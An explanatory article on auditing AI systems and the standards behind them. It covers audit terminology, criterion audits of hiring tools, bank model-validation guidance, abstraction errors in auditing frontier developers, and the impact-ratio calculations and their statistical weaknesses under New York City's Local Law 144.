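# Audits of AI models and algorithms, and the technical standards behind them

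## What an audit is and what a technical standard is

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it. The auditor compares evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and reports how far the audited company (the auditee) meets them. A criterion may be a rule in a law, a promise the company has made or a numerical threshold. Many criteria come from technical standards, documents in which a recognised body sets out terms, tests or requirements for repeated use. Several laws rely on such checks. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, and the EU's AI Act provides for "conformity assessments" of high-risk AI systems.

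Auditing is much older than AI and has a settled vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. The scope is the sites, activities and period the auditor examines. Evidence is anything that supports the truth of a statement, such as a record, a measurement or a test result. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion to produce a finding, then considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion.

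### One audit from start to end

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) turns these parts into a working procedure called the criterion audit. An independent outsider uses public criteria to determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or a standard, and publishes at least some of the results. Everyone who wrote the paper works for BABL AI, a firm that has audited hiring tools this way since 2022. The procedure is therefore based on practice, but they acknowledge that they have a business interest in audits spreading.

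Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, and employers in New York want to use it. An auditor starts with the scope, and sends a questionnaire or interviews staff to learn what components the product has. If one reads CVs and another ranks candidates, the company has to define which of them make up the audited tool.

Lam and colleagues derived fourteen criteria for audits under the New York law: eight on the statistics of how the tool treats different groups, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. They added the other six because they doubt that anyone can judge the rigour of the numbers without knowing how the company controls and ranks its risks. That is reasonable, but another firm auditing under the same law could apply an easier list.

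A criterion is usable if the auditor can tell from obtainable evidence whether the company meets it. "The company takes bias seriously" would not qualify. The governance criteria require the company to have a party accountable for bias risks, to define that party's duties, and to show that the party carried them out before the audit began. A sub-criterion also requires the party to have influence over product changes.

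The company now submits its evidence, such as the charter of a risk committee and the minutes of its meetings. The auditor reads these, asks for more if they are insufficient, and forms a first opinion. Then the auditor verifies that the evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The charter might give the committee power to block a release, but the auditor might find in the logs that engineers released three versions without telling the committee. The auditor would then compare the evidence with the criteria and find that the company has defined the committee's duties and that the committee has not carried them out.

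Other comparisons take more judgement. The company must decide what counts as a good outcome for an applicant, and the auditor must judge whether an interview or a job offer is the better measure. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that lists candidates over several pages, with recruiters mostly contacting those on the first. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the statistics, because a measure that ignores page position could miss bias in who appears on the first page.

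The audit report states whether the company met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, along with the scope and the work done. The auditee may check it for factual errors before it is issued. A certificate recording a pass or fail can follow. The consequences depend on the law or contract under which the audit was done. In New York, for example, the tool does not have to pass, as long as it has an audit less than a year old and a public summary of the results. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent of the four types of opinion, each with a fixed meaning, that financial auditors use, so passes from different firms are hard to compare.

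In this example the auditor examined the company's own work, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. In direct assessment, the auditor would test the software instead. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification because it costs less when a company runs dozens of algorithms, and because auditors who run the tests themselves are in a poor position to judge whether those tests were good. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who works only from submitted evidence also depends heavily on what the company thought to test.

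### Neighbouring terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as running the scoring software on a thousand invented CVs. The resulting measurement becomes audit evidence once somebody compares it with a criterion. People use the term loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, applies it to any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation operating it.

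In an impact assessment, someone, usually the company itself, works out whom a system could harm and how. The assessment has no pass or fail, and typically produces a ranked list of risks. The risk assessment in the hiring example is an impact assessment, and the auditor checks whether the company did it properly.

The remaining terms come from product testing, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines them. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, including tests, inspections and audits. An inspector examines an object and determines whether it conforms, sometimes by professional judgement. This definition overlaps with that of an audit, but in practice an inspector tends to look at the thing itself, such as a lift or a boiler, while an auditor uses records and interviews to see how an organisation runs something.

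Certification is a statement by a third party that the requirements are met, so an audit can result in a certificate. When a company makes such a statement about itself, the statement is called a declaration. Accreditation is a statement by an authoritative body that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent and impartial. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee in itself.

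### Who does the checking

A company that checks itself carries out a first-party audit. A customer who checks a supplier, as an employer might check the vendor of its hiring software, carries out a second-party audit. A third-party auditor is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf is still doing a first-party audit, because the company controls it. Regulators are harder to classify. ISO/IEC list those who protect consumers among the second parties, whereas ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

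*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, nearly all of them then at Google, sets out a detailed design for a first-party AI audit. The auditors are employees who work alongside the product team before launch and judge the product against the company's own declared principles. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. During scoping, the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer. While mapping what could fail, the auditors notice that failures would affect people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. They then collect the documents, including a datasheet for the training images that lists 77.8% of the faces as aged 45 or under. Tests show that the detector performs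 unevenly across under-represented groups. In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on remedies, such as retraining on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off until the customer opts in.

An outside auditor would usually arrive too late for this, and without the training data. But internal auditors' closeness to the company is also the method's weakness. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the company and that their audits can become reputation management. The criteria are also loose. A principle such as fairness does not specify how nearly equal the error rates must be, and Raji and colleagues do not set a threshold. Their cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate how the method would run but are not evidence that it improves products.

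### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor's conclusion carries. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries use two degrees, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly reads and asks questions, then concludes that nothing has come to light to suggest the auditee's statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more testing and supports the positive conclusion that the statement is right in all important respects. An auditor who has read the risk committee's charter and spoken to its chair might give limited assurance that the committee does its job. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would want to trace a sample of product releases back to committee decisions.

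Neither degree of assurance is a guarantee. A high degree of assurance also doesn't mean that the product is good, because an auditor can be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. Financial auditing still has what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors have a more modest mandate. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based partly on how much the auditor gets to see.

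### Who writes standards, and when they bind

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, whose representatives prepare its standards in technical committees. It works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on electrotechnical standards, which carry the joint label ISO/IEC. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the same text can be an international, European and national standard. For example, ISO prepared its 2026 auditing guidelines with CEN, and the text is now also a European and a British standard. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards, and Raji and colleagues take their definition of an audit from the one on software reviews and audits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for companies.

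None of these bodies can make law, so a standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. An employer could require its software vendor to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages AI, and losing the certificate would then be a breach of contract. A legislature can name a standard in a statute or, as the EU's AI Act does, presume that those who follow it have met the law. Otherwise, following a standard does not fulfil a legal duty. The British edition of the auditing guidelines, BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

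Standards apply to auditors as well as auditees. ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, sets requirements for third-party audits that lead to the certification of management systems. A law can adopt a standard as its measure of compliance, so it matters who sits on the committee that writes the standard. Lam and colleagues think the worry that companies will shape AI standards to suit themselves is warranted.

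### Two histories behind one word

The phrase "algorithm audit" grew out of research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments called audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, so that they could attribute any difference in replies to the name. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in the same way. Their opening example was the SABRE flight-booking system, in which American Airlines ranked its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system for this reason. They described five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping the site with repeated queries, running fake automated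 users, and recruiting human testers. Only the first requires the code, and they expected platforms to resist being studied. They thought human testers the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law made the automated methods legally risky.

Audits that end in a formal opinion derive from engineering and accounting. Raji and colleagues adopted the aerospace practice of listing foreseeable failures in advance and the medical device industry's "design history file", a running record of every design decision. Lam and colleagues modelled their audit on the financial audit. They do not consider an outsider's investigation without adequate access to be an audit in the conventional sense, although newspapers and researchers still use the word for both such investigations and formal audits.

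### Why governments leave the checking to auditors

Governments could audit AI models themselves, and some do part of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments, still argue for mostly private auditors. They say governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models. Much of the evidence is also confidential, and a private auditor can read it under contract and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution.

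The points about staff and speed seem stronger than the one about confidentiality. Confidentiality requires a trusted intermediary, but a public agency can be one too, as the two institutes' work with developers suggests. Brundage and colleagues would still have the state set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise auditors, and penalise negligent audits. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when a company has too much control over the checking of its own work. In that case, they say, regulators relied heavily on the manufacturer's own certification, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

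## What is examined: the model, the product, the decision process and the company

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a product that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The product runs on a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many tasks, which the vendor pays an AI developer to use. The vendor sends the model each CV with written instructions on how to score it. The product filters and sorts the scores, and the employer's recruiters work down the list and decide whom to interview. Someone who says this hiring tool has "passed an audit" could mean any of five things.

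The auditor may have examined the training data, the text from which the model learned, to find out where the developer got it, whether the developer had the right to use it, and which people the data misrepresents or leaves out. The auditor may instead have tested the model itself, for example by checking whether two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name get the same score. An audit of the product covers the model and everything the vendor has added to it, such as instructions, filters and tools like web search. An audit of the decision process also examines how far down the list the recruiters read, when they ignore the ranking and who gets an interview. An audit of governance examines how a company manages all this, including who may change the instructions and who has to approve the change. Because the example involves three companies, it also matters which one the governance auditor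 visited.

### Three layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sorts these objects into three layers. A governance audit examines the development process, quality management, incentives and division of responsibilities at the organisation that designs and distributes the model. A model audit examines the model's design, training data and test performance after its initial training and before its release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues after launch. The three layers come from IT auditing, software testing and the certification of consumer goods. The scheme has no separate layer for human decisions, so an auditor who follows it has to remember to include the people who use the product to make decisions, such as recruiters, in the application audit.

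Auditors have reason to examine the model as well as its applications, even if harm happens in the applications. Mökander and colleagues argue that a developer is responsible for the foreseeable risks at the stages it controls, and that some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are easier to deal with there. If the model marks down CVs written in slightly unusual English, every hiring product built on it may do the same, and it takes less work to find the fault once in the model than separately in each product.

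Unlike an application auditor, a model auditor often has no rule to compare the model with, because the developer knows little about what its customers will build. Mökander and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance audits, which compare something with a fixed rule, from risk audits, which are an open-ended search for what could go wrong. They recommend risk audits for the company and the model, and compliance audits for the application. A risk audit is close to an impact assessment, and it mainly produces a list of the model's limitations.

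The next auditor can use that list. If the model auditor reports having varied only the names on the CVs, the application auditor knows to vary other things. The developer can also learn what to fix from problems that turn up in use, and the governance auditor can check that the developer has a plan for collecting them. This is still a proposal, and Mökander and colleagues concede that research has yet to show how well governance mechanisms for language models work.

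### How banks validate their models

Banks have been checking models for much longer, mostly statistical ones that score borrowers, price securities or estimate losses. The best-known US rules for this were in the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covered everything from the data going into a model to the reports coming out. The regulators said a model can do damage mainly because it contains errors or because people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. A bank that applies a good mortgage model to small-business loans has the second problem, which checking the mathematics will not reveal.

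Most of this work is first-party. The bank's own staff validate the model, though they should not be the people who built it or use it. The regulator's examiners supervise the bank. The central requirement is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The regulators also warned against relying on the model's users to spot mistakes, because users seldom complain about errors that benefit them.

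Validation has three core elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators review the design and the evidence for it, preferably before anyone uses the model. They ask why the developers chose these variables and whether the data resemble the bank's actual customers. They also change the inputs slightly, because a large jump in the output suggests an unstable model.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is running, the bank keeps checking its data and code and compares its results with those of other models. It also records overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or change the model's output. If staff override it often, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.
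- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's output with what later happened. In back-testing, it uses a period from which the developers took no data.

Back-testing works well for trading losses. If a model forecasts the daily loss that a bank should exceed on one day in a hundred, the bank would expect about five such days in 500 trading days, so fifteen would suggest that the model understates the risk. Five in a single week would also be a bad sign, even if there were no others in the 500 days, and the regulators told banks to look for such clusters. The comparison is harder for a hiring tool, because the employer learns how the people it hired turned out but never sees the work of those it rejected. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down.

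Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was also supposed to stop using it, or restrict it tightly, until it had resolved them. The bank was to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. Most of this demanding list would suit a hiring product, but it mainly addresses risk to the bank. A model that treats some customers unfairly and makes money could do well on many of these tests.

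### The 2026 revision and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three elements of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but much else is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they let the timing of validation depend on the model instead of asking for a yearly review. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance still covers models bought from vendors. A bank should understand how such a model works and performs even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

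The agencies left out generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that act on their own, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a conventional credit score but not to an assistant built on a large language model that helps decide the same loan. An article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that this left bankers to sort out the problem themselves. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

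The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners may therefore look at what a system has permission to do, who can stop it and whether the bank can carry on without it.

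For generative AI, this seems a better object to examine than the model alone, but the framework is weaker as a set of criteria. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out that it creates no enforceable requirements and no new expectations for banks. An examiner can use it to decide what to ask a bank about, but not to pass or fail the bank.

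### True findings, wrong conclusions

Auditors and their readers often treat a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. This mistake is hard to notice because the finding is correct about the part. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen at a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

The company may have other models that nobody audited. A developer typically keeps many versions, including research models, early builds for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled while the company also runs a riskier model.

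The second error is configuration drift, where the model stays the same but the company changes something around it. The company might switch on a new tool, relax a filter, rewrite the standing instructions or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can change how the system behaves. If the auditor worked on a test copy, the audited set-up may have differed from the real one from the start.

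Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a dangerous request but answer two harmless-looking halves of it in separate conversations. It may also behave differently inside software that lets it work for hours and use one tool after another. Brundage and colleagues note that testing only the model can instead make an auditor too pessimistic, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

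In the last case, a company protects its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leaves the servers that store the model's weights exposed. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen. An auditor who tested only the public service would have no reason to notice that the servers were exposed.

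Brundage and colleagues argue that such errors are not rare. They base this on how AI companies work, not on a count of audits that went wrong, so the frequency is uncertain. The mechanisms are still plausible, and they are not limited to frontier developers.

### One hiring product, two audits

The CV-ranking product shows how a pass and a fail can both be correct. The figures that follow are invented.

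The developer claims that its model scores applicants without regard to sex. An auditor turns this into a criterion: across pairs of CVs that differ only in having a typical woman's or man's name, the average scores for the women's and men's names may differ by at most one point out of 100. The auditor sends the model 2,000 such pairs and finds a difference of 0.2 points, so the model passes.

The vendor has added an instruction to its product to put anyone with an employment gap of more than six months at the bottom of the list. The model applies this to men and women alike. An employer then receives applications from 200 women and 200 men who are otherwise equally qualified. Eighty of the women and twenty of the men have such a gap, often because they were looking after children. The recruiters invite the top 30 applicants. They also invite six people from the bottom of the list, five men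 and one woman, because they more readily forgive a gap spent on a failed start-up.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 | |
| No gap over six months | 120 | 180 | 67% |
| In the top 30 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Interviewed | 13 | 23 | 57% |

The employer's policy requires women's interview rate to be at least 80% of men's, and the hiring process falls far short of that. In New York's bias audits, this comparison is expressed as an "impact ratio".

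The model auditor did nothing wrong, but the test was about names, which were not the problem. The developer could hardly have tested for a rule that a customer had not yet written. An auditor of the product could have found the rule by varying the gaps in test CVs, but would have missed the recruiters' six exceptions, which lowered the ratio from 67% to 57%. Somebody has to analyse overrides, as banks do, to find those exceptions.

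The remedy depends on which part is at fault. Retraining the model would not help here, but if the vendor deleted its rule, the top 30 would contain about fifteen women and fifteen men. The vendor might argue that gaps predict poor work, and a validator checking conceptual soundness would ask for the evidence. The figures alone aren't enough to determine whether the employer broke the law. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the result, since the vendor wrote the rule and the employer chose to rely on it. Mökander and colleagues say it is unresolved how responsibility should be divided between developers and the companies that build on their models.

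### Auditing the whole company

To address abstraction errors, Brundage and colleagues propose making the company the main unit of the audit. Auditors may still examine single systems, but they should present each finding as part of an assessment of the whole company. The lead auditor combines evidence on the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance.

Each kind of evidence makes up for gaps in the others. A complete list of models guards against a variant going unaudited, and hardware records help the auditor check that the list is complete. If the company cannot explain what a large share of its chips did last month, it may have failed to mention a training run or an internal system. Governance records show who can loosen a filter and whether anyone else is told, which helps the auditor judge the risk of drift. Interviews can also show who wrote the company's documents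 and what that person stood to gain, which helps the auditor decide how far to trust them. An auditor whose scope covers the whole company has no reason to examine only the public service and ignore where the weights are kept.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of a single system takes from a few weeks to a few months. An audit that covers several systems and the company's wider practices takes months at least and requires interviews with staff in several departments. Ongoing oversight, in which the auditor may look into anything, would take several years and many subcontractors, since no single team is likely to know enough about model testing, security and corporate governance. These three kinds of audit correspond to the first three of their four AI Assurance Levels. In January 2026, they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. They also call for research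 into a standard way of combining the evidence into one picture of a company's risk, because without one, two auditors could weigh the same evidence differently.

The scope of an audit should follow from the claim that people want to rely on. The case for auditing the whole company is convincing when the claim is about the company, for instance that it keeps dangerous models under control. Other claims are narrower, and sometimes a claim spans several companies. In the hiring example, an audit of the entire AI developer would have found nothing, because the rule was the vendor's and the exceptions were the employer's. An employer worried about unfair hiring would get more for its money from an audit of its hiring process. Brundage and colleagues do not cover firms that only build on other companies' models, though they say that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has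 audited the underlying model.

### When a finding expires

Suppose the vendor deletes its rule in March and a new audit finds that the hiring process meets the employer's policy. In April the developer replaces the model with a newer version, and in May the vendor adds web search to the product. The March finding still holds for the system as it was in March, but by June no employer is using that system.

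Mökander and colleagues distinguish snapshot audits, which take place once or at intervals, from continuous audits, which track performance over time. They observe that most AI audits are snapshots and consider these inadequate for language models. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report list the assumptions behind its findings, such as the model version and the state of the filters. A finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption failed. They would also match the type of check to the speed of change. Slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture would get thorough periodic reviews, a new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover settings that change from day to day.

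The bank regulators' 2011 approach was a simpler version of this, with a review every year and a new validation after any material change. The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners also suggests that a bank reassess an AI system when something material changes. A time limit alone, like New York's one year, would not catch the changes in April and May.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. The vendor's rule about employment gaps was one sentence, and it cut women's chances of an interview by a fifth compared with a list that had no such rule. A cautious auditor might therefore ask for the tests to be repeated after every change, however small. A computer can rerun 2,000 pairs of CVs overnight. Keeping a finding about the recruiters up to date is much harder, because they can become more or less forgiving of gaps without any change to the software, and nobody will know until someone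 checks whom they have been inviting.

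## Bias audits: the calculation and New York City's record

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor when an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The audit consists mostly of counting whom the employer has selected to move forward. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and what the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

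A bias audit can be very narrow. The auditor must work out how often the tool gives a favourable result to applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Nobody has to inspect the software, check whether high scorers make good employees or look for discrimination by age or disability. The employer must make sure the audit is done even if it rents the tool, although a vendor may commission one audit for many customers to use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rule and enforces it.

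Researchers and state auditors have since found serious faults in the calculation, in how employers decide whether the law covers them, and in the city's enforcement.

### From applicants to an impact ratio

If a tool selects applicants for the next stage, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied. The result is the group's selection rate. The auditor then compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

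impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The men's ratio is 1.00, as it always is for the group with the highest selection rate.

Many tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the group's scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula.

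The city's rule includes a worked example of a tool that screens CVs. The tool selects men and women at nearly the same rate, 48% and 47%, a ratio of 0.98. The rates differ more across combinations of sex and race, as these four of the fourteen show.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
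| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The lowest ratio depends on seventeen people, and would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The rule therefore lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

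### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows even very low ones. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and one group's ratio is 0.33. The law would let the employer keep using that tool, though the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), notes that other laws against discrimination still apply.

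Readers of these audits nevertheless tend to look for a ratio of 0.80. The number comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this "four-fifths rule" is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

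The impact ratio should be read with caution, partly because comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates can give a different result. If a tool lets through 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.92, above four-fifths, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size, which matters a great deal.

### How much is chance

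The 200 applicants in the first example are a small sample of all the people the tool might assess, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different ratio. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If auditors drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true long-run ratio.

The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error here is

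√((1 − 0.50)/50 + (1 − 0.40)/40) ≈ 0.158

where 50 and 40 are the numbers of men and women selected. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.31, and e to the power of 0.31 is about 1.36. The interval runs from 0.80 divided by 1.36 to 0.80 multiplied by 1.36, or from about 0.59 to 1.09. The audit is therefore compatible with a tool that badly disadvantages women and with one that slightly favours them.

With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval shrinks to about 0.78 to 0.83, and chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. In a sample this large, even a ratio of 0.90 would be clear evidence of a real difference, although it would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The department does not require statistical significance, so an employer can post a ratio from a tiny sample without an interval.

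Having many groups makes this worse, because the formula compares each group with the one that had the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool selects half of every group in the long run, and an audit covers fourteen groups of 100 applicants each. By chance alone, the highest selection rate will typically be about 58.5% and the lowest about 41.5%, so the lowest ratio in the audit would be about 0.71. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it would be about 0.90.

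In the largest study of these audits, Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, searched for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since a report may cover several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, where the groups are smaller, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. They found no clear pattern in the other 59%.

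The 41% deserve investigation, but some of the low ratios are probably noise, and the 53% doesn't measure the share of tools that discriminate. Readers who have the group sizes can calculate the confidence intervals, but few job applicants will do so.

Auditors also calculate the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreement about which groups can serve as the comparison. If a tool selects all three members of a tiny group, an auditor may reasonably decide not to use that group as the comparison. The group then has a ratio above 1, and another auditor could publish quite different numbers from the same data.

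### Applicants of unknown sex or race

If applicants never stated their sex or race, auditors leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. The department does not let auditors guess the missing information, for example with software that infers race from names.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 20 of 40 applicants whose sex is unknown. If those 20 were all men and the 20 it rejected were all women, the tool would have selected 70 of 120 men and 45 of 120 women, a ratio of 0.64. If the reverse were true, men's selection rate would be 0.77 times women's. The tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule for either sex despite a published ratio of 0.90.

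Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits, 83% of which reported missing sex or race for some applicants. In several, the people with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to it and kept the other groups' rates unchanged. If x is the number of unknown applicants, the group's selection rate must lie between

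selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

The lower figure applies if the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, and the upper figure if it selected all of them. For the women in the example, the rates are 32% and 61%, or ratios of 0.64 and 1.21 against the men's 50%.

On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could actually have been below 0.80. That is an extreme case, and Gerchick and colleagues say the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they spread the unknown applicants across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. This figure is more realistic, but it still means that more than a quarter of the ratios can't be used to determine whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule. They recommend that auditors publish such bounds, along with the selection rate of people who did not disclose their sex or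 race, which may narrow the range.

### The top of the ranking

For tools that give scores, using the median as the cutoff causes a different problem, because it can hide disparities at the top of the ranking. If a tool ranks 100 men and 100 women and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00, even if the top 20 are 16 men and 4 women. If the employer interviews only those 20, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

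Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. All of them worked at Holistic AI, which later became one of the busiest auditors under the law. The department had first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi and colleagues argued that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because scores are unbiased only if the groups do equally well at every possible cut-off.

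In one of their theoretical cases, two groups' scores both follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in the first group and 14 in the second. The means and medians are identical, so both of the city's measures give a ratio of 1. Yet if an employer takes only people who score above 64, about 16% of the second group and 1% of the first get through. A low enough cut-off gives the first group the advantage instead.

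They then tested real scores from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to rate candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. They had the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates and made twenty comparisons, one for each model and characteristic. In four of these, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on different sides of 0.80 for at least one group. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.80 only at the company's cut-off.

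The two measures therefore agreed in sixteen of twenty comparisons, all using data from one company. However, that company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues expected little difference. For an employer who interviews the top 5%, the median is much less informative about the relevant part of the ranking.

As replacements, they proposed the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. They gave every cut-off equal weight, including ones no employer would choose, but noted that the measures improve a lot if the auditor knows roughly what proportion of candidates the employer rejects. When an employer has a fixed cut-off, calculating the ratio there seems simpler. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores.

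### Whose applicants

A bias audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The records can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. A company may rely on the pooled result if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool.

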